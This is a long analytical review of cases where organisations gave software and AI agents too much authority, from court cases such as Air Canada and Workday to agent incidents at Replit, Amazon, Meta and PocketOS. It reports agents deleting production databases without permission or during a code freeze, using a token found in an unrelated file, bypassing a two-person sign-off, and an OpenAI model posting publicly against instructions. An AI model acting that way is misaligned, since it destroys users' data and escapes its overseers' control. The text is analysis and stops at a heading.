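The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The damages look C$10 too low. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which makes C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36.)

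One can fairly object that the chatbot had no decision authority. It only gave information and could not pay a refund, and the staff who could pay one refused. On this view, the case is about a mistake on a website.

The damages against Air Canada were roughly the discount that the chatbot had described, so its message cost the airline about as much as an approved refund would have. If a company lets software tell customers its terms and nobody checks the messages first, it seems better to treat the software as acting alone in that respect. This view has limits, because Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. An airline that could prove careful testing might have escaped liability for the same wrong sentence.

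This is a mild case of over-delegation, since the sum was small and a refund would have undone the harm. The clearest failure was in governance. An employee acknowledged the mistake in writing a year before the decision, but the airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of correcting it.

Lawyers cite *Moffatt* often for such a small decision. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision, and Hedley called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a scripted menu, so the case is not evidence of how reliable language models are.

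### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A federal judge in New York had far better evidence of how officials used a language model. In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and institutions. The grantees' side won without a trial on 7 May 2026 because neither side disputed the evidence that mattered.

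In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) held that the grant terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. She also held that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) officials who effectively chose which grants to terminate had no legal power to do so. DOGE was a cost-cutting body that the president had set up. The judge permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

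The endowment's staff had already rated each grant for its connection to topics that the new administration opposed, including "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had ever administered grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox returned to the grants that staff had marked as not applicable, pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in less than 120 characters total. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

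ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, on the ground that they would shed light on Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded city governments to change their building codes. Cavanaugh confirmed under oath that he and Fox had looked only at the descriptions in the spreadsheet, not at the grant applications.

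ChatGPT had the lowest level of authority, since it advised and people decided, but even that was more than the evidence supported. Nobody had tested whether it could sort grants this way, and a test was impossible because Fox never settled on definitions for the categories.

ChatGPT probably had little influence on the outcome, though. Adam Wolfson, a senior official at the endowment, testified that the two men made clear they were also targeting grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. The acting chairman at the time spoke of wanting "a clean slate". Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to bring out why a grant might relate to DEI. His question included the words "at all", so it was likely to produce reasons. If ChatGPT had answered no for the plastics project, the officials might well have ended the grant anyway.

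Two people held most of the excessive authority in this case. DOGE would have had no power to cancel DEI grants even if better software had given it a perfectly accurate list of them. Similarly, no level of human approval could have made Robodebt's method lawful.

The record is unusually good for a lawsuit. Judge McMahon had emails, sworn testimony and the spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers, so she could compare what the officials had asked with what they later did. Most disputes over AI systems end or stall before a judge sees comparable evidence.

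### Rite Aid: alerts that nobody had tested

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of theft or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company on 19 December 2023 and filed an agreed settlement with the complaint, so no court weighed the evidence. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. It said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. The account that follows is therefore the regulator's, though much of it draws on Rite Aid's own records.

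According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid used software to compare shoppers' faces, captured on camera, with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When a match scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert with an instruction to employees' phones. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to follow it if they believed the match was correct, but the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score.

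The FTC alleges that Rite Aid's failure to test the system began with the purchase. Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product's accuracy, which the contract expressly disclaimed. It then ran a pilot in a few shops without measuring how often the alerts were wrong, and again obtained no evidence of accuracy when it changed vendors. The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid did no regular testing once the system was running, and that between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts.

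According to the regulator, training was just as limited. Company policy called for one to two hours, but Rite Aid almost never checked that employees had received any. The materials explained how to use the website and phone app and how to add people to the watchlist, but barely mentioned false matches. Rite Aid did not teach any employee how to compare two faces or judge whether an image was good enough to compare.

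Some of the errors would have been easy to find. In the same eight months, the system produced more than 2,000 alerts in which one person seemed to be in distant places within an implausibly short time, a pattern a computer can look for without knowing who anyone is. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 shops. Another, created in the Bronx, set off over 1,000 between mid-May and July 2020, nearly all in or near Los Angeles.

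Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after the software falsely matched her. Employees at another shop called the police on a Black woman because the software had matched her with an image they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The Bronx entry accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in its period, which implies a total of more than 20,000. An error rate cannot be calculated because Rite Aid mostly did not record the outcomes of alerts.

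If the allegations are right, Rite Aid over-delegated even though every alert went through an employee before it affected a customer. The company told employees what to do about a match but gave them almost no basis for doubting it. Employees also sometimes added to the harm by going further than instructed. When the instruction was only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing as instructed.

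Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Before it later uses such a system for certain purposes, it must set up a monitoring programme, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. According to the FTC, the company must also notify customers clearly, delete biometric data within five years, have its information security independently assessed and provide a yearly certification by its chief executive. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) explains that the security measures respond to a separate charge that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on protecting customers' data. The federal district court had to approve the settlement, and so did the bankruptcy court because Rite Aid was insolvent by then.

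### Lokken v. UnitedHealth: who decided?

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, is fighting a lawsuit that depends almost entirely on how much authority a program called nH Predict actually had over coverage decisions. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs claim that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, under which private insurers provide the public health insurance meant mainly for older Americans.

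In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal law preempted them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining claims concern whether the company kept to that.

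UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides staff but does not make coverage decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge noted the company's objection that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. She treated this as an argument about the merits and left it for later. The company also told her that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators had taken part in decisions to end coverage. That supports its claim that people were involved, but it does not establish whether they could realistically depart from the tool's prediction.

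No court has found how often nH Predict is wrong, so any error rate quoted from the litigation is one party's claim. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase doesn't show how often the denials were wrong, because it could consist of wrongful denials, justified ones that the company used to miss, or both. Nor can it be attributed to the software alone, because the company also brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures.

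The plaintiffs may be able to win without proving an error rate. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise that physicians would decide if doctors merely signed off on nH Predict's output, even if it predicted every patient's needs perfectly. Frequent errors by doctors who really did make the decisions would not break that particular promise.

The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covered records on how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and on what its internal AI Review Board did about the tool. She denied the plaintiffs access to the source code and underlying data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) denied the company's earlier request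 to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to the named patients.

The case against UnitedHealth is not close to a judgment. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August, the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a defence about insurance premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

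### Mobley v. Workday: delegation to a vendor

Employers that use screening software often buy it from a company that also runs it, which makes it harder to tell who delegated which decisions to whom. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's platform. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

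US law against discrimination in hiring covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that employers handed Workday part of their hiring, which would make it their agent. Workday has disputed this from the start, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the theory go forward. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected the alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed the claim that the software's results disadvantage protected groups more than others, regardless of intent.

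Her reasoning is close to this review's definition of decision authority. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes her view that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" when it recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She also saw nothing in the anti-discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person. Her reasoning rested on Mobley's allegations, and he still has to prove that Workday's tools rejected people and show on what basis.

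Control is a difficulty for the theory, because an agent normally works under the direction of the party that appointed it, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang replies that under agency law the right to control counts even if nobody exercises it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Chang is arguing for vendor liability, not reporting settled law, but this reply is persuasive. It also describes a common form of over-delegation, in which an organisation has the means to check a system but never uses them.

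Chang would classify vendors by how much their software influences the hiring decision, so a vendor whose software scores and filters applications shares in the hiring, while one whose software only stores them supplies a tool. This distinction could be hard to apply when, for example, recruiters are free to ignore a ranking but always follow its order.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty so that they could join his age discrimination claim. She treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), although Workday objected that the system's effects could differ between employers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, observed that courts grant such preliminary certification almost routinely. In July Lin extended the group to cover features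 from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024. A ruling on a motion to dismiss followed in June 2026. Duane Morris, another law firm, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits either.

Workday disclosed that its software had handled about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Chang describes them as processed, whereas Labor and Employment Law Insights describes them as rejected. Under either description, the figure does not show how many people the software itself turned away. It also counts applications rather than people, and Mobley alone made more than a hundred of them.

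Because Mobley sued no employer, the case may also end without showing what any employer knew. The employers that turned on the screening gave it whatever authority it had, and they are the ones who could explain whether they had tested it or ever reviewed the applicants it rejected.

### The disputes that reach a judge

Courts are best at deciding who is responsible for a system. Air Canada could not pass responsibility to its chatbot, and *Mobley* may extend responsibility to the vendor. Contracts between companies, by contrast, shift responsibility away from the vendor. Both of Rite Aid's vendors disclaimed the accuracy of their matches, but the FTC still held the retailer accountable.

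Breaking the law is different from over-delegating. An employer could let untested software reject applicants without breaking any law, if the rejections happened to fall evenly across protected groups. The humanities endowment, by contrast, lost a case in which the software had hardly any authority. Counting judgments against organisations therefore measures breaches of legal duties, which vary by country and industry.

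Judgments are also poor evidence of how often systems fail. Rivers needed only one screenshot to decide Moffatt's claim, and his decision doesn't show whether the chatbot misled one customer or ten thousand. People who paid the full fare and never complained are missing from every legal record. Pursuing a claim can take a long time and bring in little money, which discourages complaints. Moffatt had kept the chatbot's message and still waited fifteen months after the first application for an award of about C$800.

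Others cannot sue because they don't know that a system was involved. Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal its use of facial recognition to customers or the media, so a shopper whom staff ordered to leave had no reason to suspect that software had played a part. Mobley could guess that software was involved because his rejections came so quickly, but this is harder for applicants to guess when an employer deliberately waits two days before sending a rejection.

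Defendants can also end a case before it produces findings. Australia's Department of Human Services avoided a ruling on averaging by recalculating one woman's debt, and Michigan settled *Bauserman*. A sensible company with a weak case will often do the same, so the cases that reach judgment tend to involve unusually stubborn defendants or disputes over principle. Air Canada could have ended its case for less than C$900. If UnitedHealth settles *Lokken*, the patients may receive their money sooner, but the company's AI Review Board papers would probably stay private.

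## Companies' own accounts of decisions and access given to AI

Some companies explain their failures voluntarily. Their accounts can include details that outsiders rarely see, such as an internal error target or the exact command that deleted a database. But the company chooses what to include, and it usually writes with investors, customers or lawyers in mind.

The US property company Zillow used price forecasts to buy houses and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Replit, Amazon, Meta and a small software firm called PocketOS had trouble with AI agents that worked inside live systems or advised the people who ran them. In each case the software made a mistake, and someone had set up its use in a way that made the mistake damaging. Different people may be responsible for the mistake and for the setup.

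### Zillow Offers: a price forecast with billions to spend

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On 2 November 2021, three and a half years after Zillow Offers started, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of the company's staff.

To make an offer on a home, Zillow had to forecast what the home would sell for three to six months later. On an investor call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had tested its ability to make these forecasts with historical data and simulations (Zillow Group, 2021). The company had also told investors that its average result per home should stay within 200 basis points (two percentage points) of breaking even, because it planned to earn money from the service of buying and selling quickly rather than from betting on house prices.

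The results fell far outside that range. They were 5.76 percentage points above breakeven in the second quarter of 2021, and Zillow expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow was then trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). For a home at that price, the target range was a gain or loss of up to $8,000, compared with a gain of about $23,000 at the second-quarter rate and a loss of $20,000 to $28,000 at the rate forecast for the fourth. Inman (2021) quotes Barton as saying the error rate was "far more volatile than we thought possible".

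Meanwhile, Zillow was buying homes much faster than it could sell them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021).

News reports give several figures for that quarter's loss because they measure different things. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it now expected to sell them for less. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax. By February 2022, The Real Deal (2022) was reporting a loss of $880 million on the business and 2,000 job cuts. The number of job cuts is consistent with Zillow Group's annual report, which lists 8,005 full-time employees at the end of 2021.

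### The model, the market or the growth target

Barton argued that it would be naive to expect no more market disruptions, and that a business unable to survive one was too risky to expand. He applied this to his own company rather than blaming the market, although the pandemic had briefly frozen sales and prices had then risen at a rate he called unprecedented. His criticism is fair, and market conditions do not adequately excuse the company.

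The model's errors are a better explanation, but the kind of error matters. Zillow's annual report gives a median error of 7.26% for the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's current value, on homes that are not on the market. That is about $29,000 on a $400,000 home. The Zestimate does not forecast resale prices, but its error gives an idea of how hard it is to value a single home. Such errors largely cancel out across thousands of purchases if they are too high as often as too low. However, if the model is wrong about where the whole market is heading, it is wrong about every home in the same direction.

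A company can also overpay when its model's errors average out to zero, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose every home is worth $400,000 and a model offers $380,000, $400,000 or $420,000 with equal probability. The average offer is correct, but if owners accept only offers of at least $400,000, the company pays $410,000 on average. A company that tests its model on all homes will miss this problem, because it buys only the homes whose owners accept. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so this effect could have been large, although he did not list it among his reasons.

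Neither explanation accounts for the size of the loss. Zillow wrote down its homes by $304 million, about 7.5% of their previous value. The same percentage of its much smaller inventory at the end of 2020 would have been about $37 million. The comparison is rough because Zillow bought the earlier homes in a different market, but it suggests that rapid growth made the mistake several times more expensive.

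Zillow's growth probably also made its forecasts worse. Chief financial officer Allen Parker admitted that the company had overestimated how quickly it could scale up its operations while builders were in short supply. A home that waits for renovation sells later than planned, so Zillow had to forecast its price further ahead.

Zillow's management decided how many homes to buy, and it should have treated the second-quarter profit as evidence that the company did not understand its own prices. The result was almost three times as far from breakeven as the target allowed. The forecast was wrong by $23,000, which was a warning even though the error favoured the company. According to Fortune (2022), a record first-quarter profit had already made the company more confident and led it to speed up its buying. Zillow bought another 9,680 homes in the third quarter.

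This is a fairly mild case of over-delegation. Zillow's early tests may well have justified a small business, but not committing several billion dollars based on the forecasts after results had moved so far outside the target. The verdict would also depend on how far staff could overrule a price before an offer went out, but in his explanation Barton discussed accuracy, not who approved offers. In Zillow's favour, it had a public target and stopped when it missed it badly.

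In February, Zillow Group (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. Its pessimistic forecast had also been wrong, which supports Barton's argument that Zillow could not predict prices.

### Replit and SaaStr: a freeze without a lock

Zillow's mistake took months to become expensive, so managers had time to notice it. If an AI agent can change a live system, managers may have no time to notice a mistake before it does damage.

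In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that users depend on) of SaaStr, a business for software founders. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Wang and colleagues quote a message in which the agent reported that it had acted "without permission".

The model's error was to carry out a destructive action that its user had forbidden. The error did damage because the agent could still reach the database. The freeze was an instruction, and it evidently left the agent's access unchanged. If someone had suspended the agent's permission to change the database, the agent could have misread the instruction without doing any damage.

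Replit supplies the agent and also hosts customers' databases, so the agent's access to the database was probably a Replit default that SaaStr's founder had kept. A founder who works alone with an agent could be classed as either an organisation or an individual user. Researchers have since recreated the incident under controlled conditions.

In October 2025 Replit (2025) announced that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, during which support staff could restore them on request. Replit presented this as help for customers who delete a database by accident, so it is not an admission about SaaStr. It still addresses the same danger, whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

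### Amazon's Kiro: user error at the company that made the tool

SaaStr and Replit were separate companies. Amazon, by contrast, made the coding agent Kiro, employed the engineer who used it and ran the service that failed in the outage Kiro caused in December 2025.

Amazon has attributed the outage to user error. According to the press account that Wang and colleagues summarise, the agent had inherited its access and bypassed a two-person sign-off.

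These accounts could both be true. If an engineer had more access than a bug fix required and let an agent inherit it, the engineer made a mistake. But Amazon had decided how much access its engineers should have and whether an agent could inherit all of it, so the term "user error" leaves out the company's part in the outage.

Both accounts also give the sign-off rule too little attention. If software with one engineer's access can skip the second approval, the rule depends on people choosing to follow it. Most employees do, partly because they could lose their jobs if they didn't. Nothing similar restrains an agent, so the system that makes the change has to block it until a second person approves.

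Amazon's account of the cause also protects a product it sells. The account could still be true, but this is a reason to see the access logs before accepting it. Without the logs, the public record shows that Kiro's permissions were too broad, but not who at Amazon knew about them.

### Meta: an engineer who took the agent's advice

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum. By following it, an engineer gave employees access to sensitive user data they were not authorised to see.

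Two sources mention this incident only briefly and draw opposite conclusions from it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* blames human error, because the engineer followed the advice blindly. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, conclude that "the AI itself was the failure mode" and see a new kind of governance challenge.

The agent gave bad advice, but an engineer could presumably have followed the same advice from a colleague's post, with the same result. The advice did damage because Meta's permissions let the engineer expose the data without a second check. Meta also let the agent post in a place where staff look for answers.

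On the scale of authority levels, the agent was only advising about data access, though it seems to have decided on its own to post. Whether Meta gave it too much authority depends on details such as whether the post was clearly labelled and whether Meta had tested the quality of the agent's answers. So far, the case is weak evidence that Meta over-delegated to AI and stronger evidence that it lacked a check on changes to access.

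### PocketOS: nine seconds and a forgotten token

The PocketOS case is the best documented of the four, because both the company that lost its data and the company that hosted the data published accounts. The accounts disagree on several points, which makes the points they agree on more credible.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 it had an agent at work in Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's post, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

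1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a set of login credentials did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
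4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It erased PocketOS's recent backups along with the volume, and the newest copy he could find was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. According to his post, he had restored the old backup by the time he wrote, so his customers were working again with large gaps in their data. After 30 hours, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the rest. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* differs slightly from Crane's account, reporting a 30-hour outage.

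Railway recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the provider's own account, states that the customer got all of it back. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which matches Crane's position when he posted but not the final outcome. Small firms that had never used the agent still lost a day's normal business and had to do emergency work by hand.

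### Three permissions behind one deletion

The agent wrongly guessed that its command would affect only the staging environment. The mistake became a crisis because of the token, how Railway handled deletions and where it kept backups.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete a production volume, and that every Railway token effectively has full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, the broadest access available. But he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

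Abdelwahab and Crane may both be right, because they seem to mean different things by scope. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act. Crane wanted to limit what it can do, so that a token for domains could change only domains. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the disaster, but one restricted to production might not have if it still allowed every kind of action there.

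The second permission concerned deletion itself. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, but it destroyed the volume at once if a program sent the same request through the API, the interface that lets software control the service. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer made the same kind of deletion by mistake and asked for help on Railway's forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and pointed to a warning in the API documentation.

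Backups were the third weakness. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the API command made the customer's backups appear unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, Crane could not restore recent data himself and had to wait for Railway.

Railway, the provider, set the most dangerous defaults. PocketOS left a powerful, long-lived token in a file that the agent could read, and relied on backups that it could lose along with the original. Its founder did not know how much the token could do, which makes the decision less reckless, but he was giving an agent access to files without knowing what was in them. Railway seems at least as responsible as PocketOS, because Railway's staff knew how the API handled deletions and many of its customers probably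 did not.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as well. When deleting a volume, a program with a valid token has therefore moved from acting alone to acting unless stopped. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would protect data better but interrupt the many automated scripts that delete things on purpose. The delay is a reasonable compromise as long as somebody notices the deletion in time. In this case, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

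### The agent's confession

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself. In the reply, which Crane treats as a confession, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer, whether or not that answer matches the process that led to the action. The command, the token's permissions and the location of the file are better evidence, and Railway's account confirms the first two.

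The rule quoted in the message forbids destructive "git" commands, which act on a store of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply, though a sensible person would see that its purpose covers both. Any written list of forbidden actions will have gaps of this sort. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that the real limits have to be in the tokens and the API.

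### Who set the permission

| Case | The system's mistake | What made it costly | Who set that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Forecast resale prices badly | Purchases grew to billions of dollars | Zillow's management |
| Replit and SaaStr | Deleted a live database during a freeze | The freeze left the agent's access in place | Probably a vendor default, which the customer kept |
| Amazon's Kiro | Took a service offline during a bug fix | Inherited access and a sign-off that it could bypass | Amazon, as employer |
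| Meta | Posted bad advice | An engineer could expose data without a second check | Meta, as employer |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume on a guess | A token for the whole account and immediate deletion | Railway's defaults, and PocketOS, which left the token within reach |

Nobody in the four agent cases appears to have deliberately decided that an agent should be able to delete a database or take down a service. The agents got that authority from an engineer's account, a product's default settings or a forgotten file. An organisation that reviews only its formal approvals of AI systems would have missed most of this authority.

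### Is it only bad access control?

A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the PocketOS incident was an ordinary failure of governance. On this view the principles that would have prevented it are decades older than AI agents, and the only new element is how fast the damage happens. A careless contractor with the same token could have done the same thing. (The commentary is wrong on one detail. It describes the delete command as unauthenticated, whereas the command carried a valid token, which is why Railway's system obeyed it.)

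The best evidence for this argument is a customer's post on Railway's forum eleven days earlier. The customer decided to delete one of two conflicting volumes and chose the wrong one. The post does not mention an agent, but the interface, the immediate deletion and the loss of production data were the same in both cases.

But the customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas the agent had a problem with credentials and no one had told it to delete anything. Abdelwahab points out that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Railway had built its API on the assumption that a valid request reflects what the customer wants, which is less safe to assume when the request comes from an agent.

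Agents also find permissions that people leave alone. A forgotten token in an unrelated file is a small risk if the only people who open the folder have no reason to use it, but a much larger one if software searches the files for anything that will complete its task. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer reassured another, sungkhum, that there was no danger without a key lying in "a random file". That is true, but plenty of companies have such files.

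The number of tasks matters too, even if an agent is no more careless than a person. If one task in 10,000 ends in a destructive misuse of the available access, a developer who does ten tasks a day would cause such an accident about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. An agent that does 500 tasks a day would cause one about every 20 working days.

The claim is mostly right about the remedy but understates the risk. Better access control would have prevented or limited the damage at PocketOS, Amazon and probably SaaStr. The Meta case fits the claim less well, because the agent there did its damage through a person who already had the necessary access. AI makes overly broad permissions lead to harm more often, so the old advice about permissions is more urgent.

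Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an IBM study in which 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. The figure covers only organisations that had a breach. If 90% of the others also lacked proper controls, the missing controls would do very little to explain why some organisations had breaches and others didn't.

### Least privilege for an agent

Least privilege usually means giving people the access their job requires, but an agent's access has to fit the task, because an agent may fix a test page in the morning and a payment system in the afternoon. Aaron Rose of Check Point, quoted by ITPro, argues that each agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and real-time audit trail. Check Point sells security products, but the advice is sound and would have kept Kiro from inheriting an engineer's access.

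Railway now recommends a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

Such limits also help with a dilemma that Wang and colleagues describe, in which users must either let an agent run by itself or approve every step. If an agent can reach only a test environment with no valuable data in it, the worst it can do is waste time. Considering risk alone, an organisation could then let it act without approval there, and people could save their attention for when its work moves to production. Narrow access therefore lets an organisation justify a higher authority level than it otherwise could.

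### What companies leave out

Each party to these incidents has a reason to describe them in a particular way. In his post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length and says little about his own company's decision to keep the token where an agent could read it. He also says he has contacted lawyers. The title of Abdelwahab's post blames the AI, and much of the post advertises Railway's other products.

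Companies' accounts are more credible when they admit something damaging to themselves. Railway had no commercial reason to concede that its token process led customers towards excessive access, so the concession is probably accurate. Barton's refusal to blame the housing market is probably credible for the same reason. Two weeks earlier, though, Zillow had attributed a pause in buying to a labour shortage, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that its trouble with pricing soon became clear. The backlog was real, but Zillow's first explanation left out the more embarrassing pricing problem.

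A company's figures are generally more reliable than its explanations. Zillow reported its write-down in accounts filed with the US securities regulator, where a false number could bring legal trouble, but no regulator checks claims about why the forecasts failed.

In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database after being asked to analyse a connection error. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. One of these statements may be mistaken, or Railway may have added the review step later. The thread contains no reply from the company, so the report remains unverified.

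Publicity may also affect how an incident ends. When the customer with two volumes asked in April whether Railway could restore the lost data, an employee replied in the thread that the deletion was permanent. Crane's post about PocketOS went viral, and Railway recovered his data.

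## AI developers' reports on their own agents

When an AI developer reports on an incident involving its own agent, the same company trained the model, chose its safeguards and employed the staff responsible for monitoring it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had acted outside their intended bounds, in some cases inside other organisations' computer systems. Much evidence is available about what OpenAI had allowed and what its staff noticed, because the company published a technical report and gave outside researchers access, and because the state of California is now suing it.

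### A model that posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use of it. In one test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model followed those instead.

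OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cite it. The harm was slight, since other people only gained a better training method, but a confidential document could have leaked in the same way.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, which had been acting alone for long stretches. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then restored limited access, and the model now acts unless stopped. This is roughly how a cautious organisation should behave, because OpenAI gave the model little authority at first and withdrew it when problems appeared.

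The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the safeguards missed only low-severity misbehaviour. In one of these misses, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, which another grader might well have rated as more severe.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its security staff found evidence that its agents had taken part in an attack on another company.

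### Six weeks of warnings

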